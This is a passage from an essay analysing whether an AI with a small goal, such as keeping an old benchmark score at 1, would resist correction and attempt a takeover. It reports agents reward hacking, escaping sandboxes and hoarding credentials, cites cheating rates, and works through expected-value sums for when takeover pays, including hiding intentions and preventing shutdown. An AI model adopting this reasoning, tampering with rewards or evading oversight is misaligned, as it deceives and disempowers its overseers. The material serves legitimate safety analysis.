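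Imitation probably mattered too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when the cheat was labeled as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents were later given a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. An agent that joined the message board during the attack found hundreds of examples to follow, and may have followed them without a strong desire of its own for a score.

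The AI in the thought experiment also differs from the agents in that it wants its entry to stay at 1 long after the test is over. The agents aimed their deception almost entirely at an automated scorer that would run once, and they gave hardly any thought to people who might later look at the results and throw them out. The records contain no evidence that the agents had goals extending beyond the scoring.

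The agents also did not attempt a takeover. They gathered far more access and credentials than they had a use for, often in the vague hope that these would help the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour. But there is no sign that they tried to put themselves beyond human control, and people ended the episode by ordinary means. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions.

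Cotra nevertheless considered the motives much closer to those of a takeover than anything seen six months earlier. A typical cheat in 2025, such as editing a file of tests, took minutes. In early 2026, METR described one that lasted hours, in which a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks and then tried to hack into METR to restore it. The July agents pursued projects for about five days, and some of those projects might have needed weeks. Models will now work longer to cheat, but an agent can spend a week on a cheat without caring about its score the week after.

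It is also unclear how much the hacking theme contributed. Cotra thought the impossibility of the tasks mattered more, and mentioned a biology task from OpenAI's report in which a necessary tool was missing. The agent also broke out of its sandbox and cheated on that task. Researchers could settle the question by running the same models on different impossible tasks, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model.

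### How often current models cheat

The July agents were working under unusual conditions. The best current figures for cheating under ordinary conditions are much lower, at least for some models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat while doing everyday work. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

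| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences in rank are therefore not very informative, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

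Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with a scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that has to free up space in shared storage deletes a large file that another team is still using. The agent behaves badly to get a narrow result, but no score or record is involved. Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9% therefore doesn't mean that it was trying to change a number in half of its runs. The scenarios measure willingness to take improper shortcuts. An AI like the one in the thought experiment would need that willingness, but many other AIs could have it too.

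Low cheating rates on everyday work may not carry over to harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions of them. Thaman suggests that developers' training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains within reach. The July incident began with the extreme case, impossible tasks. Thaman also found that simple changes to make the test environment harder to exploit, which are easier than improving models' motives, cut cheating by about 88% without making the models less successful at the tasks.

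Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Nolan that recent models cheat and deceive at far higher rates than earlier ones. Evidence from the British government's AI Security Institute partly conflicts with this. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in every one of its capability tests, but according to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and how readily it cheated, and attributed the differences between models to training methods. When users challenged the models about breaking the rules, fewer than half of the models called it wrong. Gray Swan's results fit the institute's view better than Bengio's, since two of the most capable models available are among those that cheat least.

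OpenAI's place at the top of the table is striking so soon after July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR could not confidently measure its ability. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheats in about one run in ninety. OpenAI may have made real progress, or the model may have learned to cheat only where nobody will notice, which Christiano worries could happen. The rate alone is not enough to tell which, especially as the tests include nothing like a five-day run with a thousand other agents.

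Other developers have also had trouble predicting such behaviour. After incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see what a model does when breaking the rules is the only way to get the score.

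## Why securing one number could call for control of the world

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a way to produce correct flags within hours, and then spent days trying to stop a scorer from rejecting them. The AI in the thought experiment faces a similar problem for much longer. Once it can write to the database, it can change the 0.71 to a 1 in a moment. Whether the entry stays at 1 depends on what people and other machines do afterwards, and any reason to seek control of the world would have to come from that dependence.

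### Writing the value and keeping it

The simplest threat is that somebody restores the entry. An engineer who notices that the database doesn't match an old report can copy the right value from a backup. To prevent this, the AI would need control of the database, the backups and the accounts of everyone with permission to edit them. That is a lot of access, but it is all within one company.

People could also switch the AI off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates this danger with computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that such a machine has a reason to disable its off-switch. The database AI's situation differs slightly, because the entry stays at 1 whether or not the AI is running. Being switched off matters to it only because it could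 no longer guard the entry. Retraining is a threat for the same reason, since an AI with a new goal would not defend the entry and might report the edit.

Or people could build a rival, perhaps an AI trained to find and correct false records. They could do this anywhere with enough chips and electricity, so controlling one company would no longer be enough.

An AI that locked engineers out of a data centre to protect one database entry would worry many people outside the company, even though hardly any of them would care about the entry itself, and they could do something about it. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, explained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that AIs which have taken over their own servers can refuse orders there, but that people can still destroy the servers. Each step the AI takes to protect its number therefore gives more people a reason to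 stop it, and it needs more control to deal with them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) describes a similar dynamic, in which an AI that expects people to object to its plans may find it useful to act against them first. This escalation helps explain how a dispute over one entry could grow into a takeover, but it also gives the AI a good reason not to start the dispute.

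None of this requires the AI to want more of anything. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats control over oversight and feedback as a source of conflict separate from competition for physical resources. Achieving a goal and making sure it stays achieved are different tasks, even when the goal sounds safe. Conitzer considers giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, and warns that it might first launch other powerful AIs to make sure its shutdown had worked.

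### A hundred-year example

Whether a takeover is worth the risk depends on how much safer control would make the entry. Suppose the AI equally values each of the next 100 years in which the entry stays at 1, and values nothing else. If it edits the entry quietly, there is a 5% chance each year that somebody permanently reverses the edit. If it attempts a takeover and succeeds, that yearly chance falls to 0.1%. If the attempt fails, the AI gets none of the years it values.

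Let *r* be the yearly chance of reversal and *s* = 1 − *r* the chance that the entry gets through a year. It gets through two years with probability *s*², three with *s*³, and so on. The expected number of good years out of *n* is the sum of these probabilities:

*E* = *s* + *s*² + … + *s*ⁿ.

Multiplying this by *s* gives *s*² + *s*³ + … + *s*ⁿ⁺¹. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves *E*(1 − *s*) = *s* − *s*ⁿ⁺¹, and since 1 − *s* is just *r*,

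*E* = *s*(1 − *s*ⁿ) / *r*.

For the quiet edit, *s* is 0.95 and 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, so *E* = 0.95 × 0.994 / 0.05, or about 18.9 years. For a successful takeover, the same formula gives about 95.1 years.

If *q* is the probability that a takeover succeeds, then attempting one is worth *q* × 95.1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 years. This is more than 18.9 when

*q* > 18.9 / 95.1 ≈ 0.20.

An AI that gave itself a one-in-four chance would therefore make the attempt, even though it would expect to fail.

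How strongly the AI cares about the number makes no difference to whether it would prefer a takeover, because making each good year worth a thousand times as much to it would multiply both sides of the comparison by a thousand. A goal that looks trivial to people therefore offers no protection if it is the AI's only goal. A second goal that a takeover would damage might offer some, even if the AI cared about it only mildly.

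The 20% figure is much less robust. The table shows what happens to it when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Good years after a quiet edit | Good years after a successful takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18.9 | 95.1 | 20% |
| A quiet edit faces a 20% yearly chance of reversal | 4.0 | 95.1 | 4% |
| A quiet edit faces a 1% yearly chance of reversal | 62.8 | 95.1 | 66% |
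| The 5% chance halves every year | 90.4 | 95.1 | 95% |
| After any reversal of a quiet edit, the AI loses one year and writes the 1 again | 95.0 | 95.1 | 99.9% |
| A takeover only reduces the yearly chance to 1% | 18.9 | 62.8 | 30% |

The most important assumption is that a reversal is permanent. If the AI can simply write the 1 again, it loses only about five years in a century to a 5% yearly chance of correction, and a takeover gains it almost nothing. People who restore the entry become a serious threat only if they also prevent another edit, by locking the AI out, retraining it or switching it off.

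A constant 5% is also hard to believe for an old test score. Somebody might well check the score in the months after the edit, but few people will audit the results of a model that nobody has used for thirty years. If the danger fades as people lose interest, the AI does best to keep quiet and wait.

Other changes to the example make a takeover more attractive. If the AI wanted the entry to keep its chosen value for a full century, and placed no value on a shorter period, a quiet edit would have a 0.6% chance of achieving this, compared with 90.5% after a successful takeover. The AI would then attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above about 0.7%. The example also leaves out bargaining and assumes that the AI would lose only the entry if its attempt failed.

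Kovarik and colleagues argue that a model can test an argument about AI risk only if it includes the features the argument depends on. For the argument that a powerful AI would get around any restriction, those features might include people who respond flexibly to what the AI does, or restrictions that exist inside the AI's world, where it can tamper with them. A model in which the AI chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" would be useless for this purpose. The hundred-year example has much the same fault, because it treats takeover as a single action with an assumed chance of success. It can show that a tiny goal could justify an enormous gamble, and which quantities that depends on, but not the real values of those quantities.

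### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent

In the example, the AI is given its goal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. Suppose we send it a large reward because something in the world pleases us. The agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased us, and nothing it observes can prove this wrong.

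Michael Cohen went through the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the box that displays how good the world is and the camera that reads it. The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people would. To play an unfamiliar video game well, for example, it has to guess early on what earns points.
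2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it runs a test if the answer is likely to be worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that its designers had in mind.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

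Under the first and third assumptions, the agent takes seriously the possibility that its reward depends on what the camera sees and not on the box. Under the second and fourth, it tests this by putting a different number in front of the camera. Its best plan after that is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. People would object, but under the last two assumptions the agent would probably win.

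Cohen noted that the third assumption can fail. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and software that evaluates the game, so a rational chess program would never test the more complicated one. The argument applies to agents whose work already requires a detailed picture of computers, cameras and people, because the hypothesis that reward comes through a physical channel then adds little complexity.

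One of the hosts asked why such an agent wouldn't just change a line of its own code, which ought to be much easier than taking over the world. Many people ask the same question about the database story. In the example Cohen gave in reply, the agent thinks its reward is the number in a particular memory cell, and sets that number to the maximum. It would still expect people to shut it down the next day. To get close to the maximum reward over the long run, it also has to prevent anyone from ever overriding the cell or running a different program.

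It would also refuse, as the paperclip maximiser does, to rewrite its goal so that any number satisfied it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that the ability to modify itself is harmless in an agent that evaluates the future by its current goal, but only in the sense that the agent won't corrupt that goal. The goal's persistence is part of the problem for anyone who disagrees with it. *The Veto Variable* also concludes that an agent may treat the people who set and enforce its goal as another part of the environment to reshape.

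Cohen doubted that a somewhat weaker agent with the same motives would cause a smaller disaster, because people would turn off an agent that did anything alarming, and it would lose its future reward. An agent that understood this would do nothing alarming until it could stop them.

After taking over, the AI might keep gathering energy, since more energy can always make the camera a little safer. Cohen expected the agent to use that energy even if it only raised its chance of a million years of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. In the hundred-year example, cutting the danger after a takeover from 0.1% a year to 0.01% adds only about four years to the 95, but an AI that has no other use for the energy gives up nothing to get them. So the AI would compete with people for every last source of energy only if it saw no downside to using more. But control over people accounts for most of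 the gain, so even an AI that disliked waste could think it worth having.

### Taking the fish

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to how developers now train AI. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the source of reward is outside the agent's environment, so the agent can affect its reward only by acting in that environment. But if an AI acts in the real world, the computer that stores its reward is part of its environment.

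Their analogy is a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. The training works while the cub is small. Once it is a grown grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and no longer has a reason to perform.

The AI in the argument never gets a chance to tamper with its reward during training. Later, when it understands computers and machine learning well enough, it looks for what its past successes had in common. In each case, a high number ended up in a certain memory location. Writing there directly would let it do perfectly on every future task and have the maximum reward at every moment, instead of only when it satisfied a request. Since people would stop this if they noticed, the AI also has to prevent them from turning off the computer. It needs electricity and spare parts for as long as it wants reward, and securing them might mean controlling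 much of the economy. Until it has a workable plan, it hides its intentions and behaves well.

Such an AI would lose little by waiting. In the hundred-year example, suppose that it postpones its attempt by ten years and edits nothing in the meantime. A successful takeover then yields 86.0 good years instead of 95.1. If its chance of success today is 30%, waiting is better as long as the chance rises above about 33%. This assumes that nobody retrains or replaces the AI while it waits. Developers usually replace their models in much less than ten years, so an AI might have to act before it was ready or give up.

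Bengio and colleagues call tampering the uniquely rational choice for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. Whether it is depends on how much reward the agent could get honestly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result, assuming that the tampered reward is more than twice as large as any legitimate one. If reward can't exceed 1, that assumption is false for an AI that can already earn 0.71. An AI that could honestly earn 0.71 a year for a century would be risking 71 units of reward to win 95.1, so it would need about a 75% chance of success to make tampering worthwhile. If it expected its developer to retire it after three years but still cared about the whole century, it would be risking only about two units, and a little over 2% would be enough. The AI in the database story earns nothing by honest work, because good work done today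 doesn't change an old score.

The bear analogy is also less helpful than it seems, because the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it, and training only taught it a way to get them. A model doesn't want reward before training. If it ends up wanting reward, training must have produced that desire, and Turner questioned whether training would do so.

Bengio and colleagues note that an agent may never receive another reward after training, and expect it to keep acting as though rewards would come. If rewards have stopped, there may be no memory location left to seize. It is unclear whether the AI would then try to restart the training software, settle for some other number, or carry on with its tasks.

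### Rewards that people can change later

Neither of these arguments gives an AI much reason to care about an old database entry. Cohen's agent would also test whether editing the entry changed the rewards it received afterwards, and would find that it didn't. A reply to Cotra's 2022 essay, though, described a kind of training in which old entries would matter.

Cotra considered letting developers lower a reward retroactively when they discover bad behaviour. Suppose a model earns 0.9 in March for a program that seems to work. In June, an audit finds that the program cheats, so the developers change the stored reward to 0 and train the model on the corrected record. The reward that finally shapes the model is the one on record after the last correction. A model that wants reward therefore has a reason to care whether its old entries stay high and who can edit them.

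According to the reply, this would have three consequences. The AI might want to set all its past rewards to the maximum. It might also worry that if other AIs took over without its help, they would punish it by lowering its rewards. And limiting an AI to short tasks would no longer be a reliable safeguard, because even an AI that cared only about its reward for today's task would have a reason to think about who will control the records in the future.

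The idea of raising past rewards is closer to the database story than anything in Cohen's or Bengio's argument, since the AI wants a particular value in an old record and somebody might correct it. But training can teach a model to care about corrections only for as long after a reward as developers actually make them. If developers never correct a reward after three months, a model that stops caring after four months gets exactly as much reward as one that cares forever. Training would favour neither, so if a model did care about the record forever, that would be partly an accident.

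The fear of punishment by other AIs is more speculative, since the winners of a takeover would have to bother to look up who had helped them. The point about short tasks seems more solid, because it requires only that the reward can still change after the task ends. It also creates a dilemma for developers. Correcting rewards retroactively gives a model less to gain from hidden cheating, but it does this by extending the period over which the model has reason to care about its record.

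### Caring about the distant future

All of these arguments apply only to an AI that cares about what happens years from now. An AI could be able to plan that far ahead without caring about the outcome, just as an adviser can draw up a thirty-year plan for a client and never think about it again. On Hear This Idea, Cohen agreed that an agent interested only in its next five rewards, or one that heavily discounts later rewards, should not behave in the way he described. Such agents already exist. In the hundred-year example, even a moderate discount of 10% a year raises the chance of success that the AI needs from 20% to 66%.

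Early in 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems planned effectively only over a fairly small number of steps. That is now out of date, because the July agents carried out five-day projects, but those agents showed no sign of caring about anything beyond the scoring.

That could change, whether or not developers want it to. A company that wants an AI to run a business for years has some reason to reward it for results that take years to appear. But training on such results is slow, and a developer in a hurry will prefer tasks it can grade within a day.

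### Wanting the number itself

Cohen had two replies to people who doubt that AIs will want reward. The first was that an agent that gets far more reward than any person could is probably trying to get it. The second was that an agent that has to succeed at unfamiliar tasks must learn what success means as it goes along, and it can learn this only from something it observes, such as a game's score or a user's praise. Whether or not we call this observation reward, it reaches the agent through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with.

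This shows that a capable agent will pay attention to such signals, but not that it will want them for their own sake. A new employee watches the manager's face to find out what the job requires. An employee who wants to do the job well has no reason to drug the manager into a permanent smile, because the smile would no longer carry any information. Likewise, an agent that treats its score as evidence of something else has a reason to keep the score accurate. Cohen would answer that no observation can rule out the hypothesis that the score is all that matters. That is true, but as long as the agent doesn't tamper with the channel, no observation can rule out the opposite hypothesis either. Tampering would test the two hypotheses, but whether the agent would want to run that test depends on what it already cares about.

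Shulman made a similar point in an earlier conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that, with unlimited experience, reinforcement learning would ideally produce a mind that hacks its own reward. Yet many people would refuse to be wireheaded even if they knew they would never want to stop once they had tried it, because they care about their children and not about the feeling that their children are well. An AI that stayed honest when it could have hacked its servers to give itself a perfect result would, in one sense, have failed to generalise correctly. When Bengio and colleagues describe tampering as the uniquely correct way to generalise, "correct" just means "earning the most reward". Shulman's example shows that learners can reliably fail to generalise correctly in this sense, and that this failure is often a good thing.

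The way some systems plan gives another reason to doubt the database story. *Reward Function Design* explains that when a design trains a separate component to estimate how good a situation is, the system generally judges far-sighted plans by that estimate rather than by the true reward. The estimate matches the true reward in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones. A plan to seize the reward computer would be extremely unfamiliar, so its estimated value might be far too low, or the estimate for some other strange plan might be far too high. This makes the database story less likely, but it doesn't make such a system safe.

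### Whether a takeover could succeed

Cohen's last two assumptions are harder to dispute than they look, because they concern a "sufficiently advanced" agent. An agent that keeps losing to people in a contest it could have won isn't sufficiently advanced. The assumptions leave open whether a takeover is possible at all for a given system, and whether anyone will build a system capable of one.

In his second conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman called the position of AIs that wanted to revolt "astonishingly difficult". While people control the servers, such AIs have to keep producing whatever people rate most highly, which could include good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion, and training keeps adjusting them towards better ratings. No human conspiracy has ever worked under such conditions. But almost all the controls on an AI are software, and computer security is much worse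 than physical security. AIs that had secretly defeated those controls could also wait until people had built robots and automated their armies, and then have the armies stop obeying orders.

Shulman put the probability of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. This is an estimate of how likely a takeover is to happen, whereas the 20% in the hundred-year example is the chance of success at which one particular AI would find an attempt worthwhile.

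Other AIs might help people to resist. Christiano expected a single misbehaving system to face opposition from all the rest. Cohen was more pessimistic, and imagined a very advanced agent telling its AI guards that it was about to take over and would secure maximum reward for all of them if they kept quiet. Guards that wanted reward would have no reason to refuse, but others might well do so, so the argument depends on all these AIs wanting reward. July's events still give Cohen's worry some support, since hardly any of the agents considered alerting a human.

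Bengio and colleagues accept that AI may not yet be able to overpower humanity, but they think it is dangerous to rely on that remaining true. People stopped the July agents by ordinary means, and nothing in that episode suggests that the agents had anything like a one-in-five chance of taking over the world. But an AI would decide whether to try based on its own estimate of its chances. If it badly overestimated them, it might try with no real prospect of success, and could do serious damage before people stopped it.

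## How limits on a goal change the incentive

In the hundred-year example, a 20% chance of success was enough to make a takeover worthwhile. That figure depends on the AI caring about the whole century. If it cares only about the next year, a quiet edit is worth 0.95 good years and a successful takeover 0.999, so the attempt is worthwhile only if

*q* > 0.95 / 0.999 ≈ 0.951.

The AI would now need about a 95% chance of success, although its abilities and the people around it haven't changed. It would gain 0.049 of a year, or about 18 days, if a takeover succeeded, and lose nearly the whole year if it failed.

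### Five versions of the goal

The table keeps the example's yearly dangers, 5% after a quiet edit and 0.1% after a takeover, and changes only what the AI wants.

| What the AI wants | What more power would add | Chance of success a takeover needs |
|---|---|---|
| The entry reads 1 at least once | Nothing, once the AI can write to the database | No chance is high enough |
| The entry reads 1 for a day | A day's protection | 99.99% |
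| The entry reads 1 for ever, and every year counts equally | Protection without end | 1.9% |
| The number is as large as possible | Storage for longer numbers | Close to zero, if storage can always grow |
| The AI is as certain as possible that the entry is right | More checks and more protection | Depends on what these cost |

An AI that wants the entry to read 1 just once may still have to break into the database. But taking over the world would include taking control of the database, so it can hardly be easier than breaking into the database alone. With the one-day goal, a takeover's chance of failure would have to be below about 1 in 7,300, and the AI would have to complete it that same day.

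A goal that lasts "for ever" is far more dangerous. As the time horizon grows, the expected number of good years approaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 after a quiet edit and 0.999 / 0.001 = 999 after a takeover. The AI would therefore attempt a takeover even with about a one-in-fifty chance of success. If it valued the edit only if it lasted for ever, a takeover that left a fixed 0.1% risk each year would be useless, because the entry would almost certainly change eventually. The AI would have to keep reducing the risk. Halving it every year would limit the total risk to about 0.2%, but each halving might take more resources than the last.

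*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an AI that cares only about one small region of space could still use matter from elsewhere to build stronger defences around that region. Once it could build probes that copy themselves, taking another star would use so few resources that even a tiny improvement in security would justify it.

An AI that wants to store the largest possible number in a database field can finish its task if it accepts the field as it is. A common eight-byte field holds whole numbers up to about nine quintillion, so the AI would write that number and stop. The goal has no upper limit only if a longer field counts, as it did for Alexander's cancer-curing AI. Each extra bit then doubles the largest number the AI can store. If the AI values the number in proportion to its size, it would risk everything for a slightly better than even chance of one more bit,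 or a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten more.

### Counting paperclips again

Asking for a fixed number of clips is a natural remedy for the paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep working. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI that has to make exactly one million. After making them, it can't rule out that it miscounted or that its memories are false, so it always has some reason to count again. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists this kind of case under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI converts most resources into infrastructure for some goal, at our expense.

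Suppose the AI starts with a 1% chance of having the wrong number, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.9 percentage points to *p*, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. All the recounts together can't add more than one point, but each adds something, so an AI with no other use for its time or the world's resources would never stop recounting.

Such an AI keeps testing only if it has nothing to lose by doing so. Bostrom's 2012 version, with 32 paperclips, explicitly includes the condition that testing has "no relevant cost" to the AI. If a recount takes away even a millionth of the value of the AI's whole goal, the AI stops after four.

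Most people have other things to do, so they don't keep recounting their paperclips. An AI with only one goal has nothing else to do, but it can still have something to lose. If it is already 99.9999% sure that it has its million clips, a takeover could raise that probability by at most one in a million. If the takeover had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and people would melt down the clips after a failure, the expected loss would be about a thousand times the largest possible gain, so the attempt would not be worthwhile. This argument is less reassuring about an AI that has already taken over for some other reason, since it could use everyone else's resources for recounts at almost no risk.

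A deadline helps more than a fixed quantity does. If the clips have to exist by midnight, counting them at one in the morning can't change the outcome. But the wording matters. The philosopher Gallow gives the example of an AI that has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would only delay the milk, but after delivering it, the AI could keep checking forever that it was milk. A deadline of ten minutes avoids this problem, as long as the AI places no value on knowing afterwards whether it succeeded.

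The AI in the database story can easily reread its entry. A more serious doubt is whether it edited the right database. Developers do test models with fake files, so the AI might reasonably think there was a 10% chance that it had changed a decoy. Rereading the entry wouldn't help, because a decoy would also show a 1. To find out, the AI would have to explore systems it had no permission to enter, and this could lead it to gather much more access than doubt about a paperclip count would.

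### An AI that sets its own reward

If the goal is reward itself, the outcome may be much better. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* suggests that the most common failure of advanced AI might be to "brick" itself. It would raise its own reward in a loop, ignore all commands and lose interest in everything else. Developers would have to keep strengthening the safeguards around the reward just to get any work out of it. An older discussion considers hackable rewards as a safety valve, in the hope that an AI that escaped human control would get to its own reward before it did much harm, and stop there.

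An AI could well change the number and stop there, without taking over the world, if its reward has a maximum, it can set the reward to that maximum itself, and it cares only about a task that ends today. It would then have what it wanted, and nothing anyone did tomorrow would matter to it.

With a longer horizon, the AI would also have to keep people from switching it off, as Cohen pointed out. Wikipedia describes a wireheaded agent as indifferent to anything in the outside world that doesn't affect its survival. Suppose that a company shuts down an unresponsive model after a week, and that the model values every day of maximum reward over the next century equally. If it openly stopped working, it would get seven of those days. A successful takeover would give it about 34,700, so trying would be better than stopping work even if the chance of success were one in 4,000. Working normally while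 hiding its intentions might be better than either. The AI in the database story is safer in this respect, because its entry can stay at 1 after someone has switched it off.

Developers would also fix an AI that stops working when it reaches its reward, because no company can sell one. They would retrain it or protect the reward better, and try again. Models that stopped working early would never be released, so this process would tend to remove the AIs whose problem was easiest to notice. Those that remained might have no interest in their reward, as Turner would expect, or might have learned not to touch it while anyone could respond.

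### Minsky's example and the 2026 proof

A bounded goal can also create a demand for raw material, as in Minsky's example of an AI whose goal is to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. The attribution is slightly uncertain, since LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* credits the idea to Minsky only as a possibility, and in slightly different words. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells it as an AI that turns the whole Earth into computing resources. The AI may know that people would object, but it is looking for the plan most likely to produce a proof, and leaving resources for other purposes would make a proof less likely.

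The goal is bounded because one proof is enough. But until the AI finds a proof, it doesn't know how much computing the search will take, and more might always help. This differs from the database story, where the edit is easy and the AI would want power mainly to protect the edit.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how often prime numbers occur. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, which runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to a proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge chose the initial approach, and Claude did much of the work near the end. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in a post arguing that an ordinary $200-a-month AI subscription would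 not have been enough, notes that Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power the proof took. It evidently took much less than a planet's worth, and there are no reports that Claude used any computing power that Anthropic had not provided.

The proof shows that an AI can solve this problem without first seizing the Earth. As a prediction about the first AI to prove the hypothesis, Minsky's example was wrong.

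The example is still valid as an argument about incentives. It concerns an AI that wants only a proof, expects more resources to help, and can take them. Nothing suggests that Claude wanted a proof for its own sake, and the computers it already had were enough. A closer test would be a problem that an AI could not solve with the resources it had been given. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in roughly that position, and they took access that nobody had offered them.

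Other people drew a different lesson from the proof, about what AI can do. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls this remark and argues that an AI this good at mathematics may soon be good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly. Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, takes this view seriously but also considers that such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If Häggström and Yudkowsky are right, a future AI's chance *q* of a successful takeover should go up, but the proof is little evidence of whether the AI would want to attempt one.

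The way mathematicians checked the proof is also a good example of recounting when each recount takes time. Alpöge wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A checker can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend running several independently written ones, in the hope that they don't share a bug (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Sutherland, who ran some of these checks with Anthropic's own coding tool, reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of people compiled the code themselves, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People could have kept writing new checkers, each of which would have made an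 error slightly less likely, but they had better uses for their time.

Breitner mentions a worry closer to the database story, that an AI might exploit a bug in a checker instead of proving the theorem. He has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. An AI would have a reason to try it if it wanted only for the checker to accept its work, but not if it wanted a proof.

### Short horizons

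Because the wording of a goal matters so much, several researchers have looked for general rules that would keep an AI's ambitions small. Whether training could reliably produce an AI that follows such a rule is a separate problem.

The simplest limit is to count only what happens up to a fixed date. In the one-year example, this raised the chance of success needed to make a takeover worthwhile from 20% to 95%. But that calculation assumed only a 5% danger during the year. If the AI expects an audit next week that has a 90% chance of permanently reversing its edit, a quiet edit is worth only about 0.1 good years, and a takeover would be worthwhile with about a 10% chance of success. A short horizon therefore removes the motive to prepare for distant threats but not the motive to deal with immediate ones.

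Developers might instead have the AI gradually discount the future. This can also help, as in the hundred-year example, but it is weaker than a cut-off. Bostrom considered an agent that discounts future resources at a steady rate. Such an agent would keep expanding, because it discounts the resources used by a probe launched in 100 million years by the same factor as the benefit. If launching a probe is worthwhile today, launching a similar one later can be worthwhile too. A very high discount rate could make even the first probe not worth launching, but would also make the AI a poor choice for any project that takes years to produce benefits.

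### Impact penalties

Another approach leaves the goal alone and charges the AI for side effects. Turner's version, called attainable utility preservation, uses a set of other tasks that the AI isn't supposed to be doing. Before each action, the AI estimates how much the action would change its ability to do them, compared with doing nothing. In simplified form, the AI maximises

reward for the assigned task − *λ* × average change in ability to do the other tasks,

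where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so the rule discourages both breaking things and gathering power. If a factory robot smashes a machine, it can no longer do the tasks that need the machine. If an AI takes over the world, it can suddenly do almost anything.

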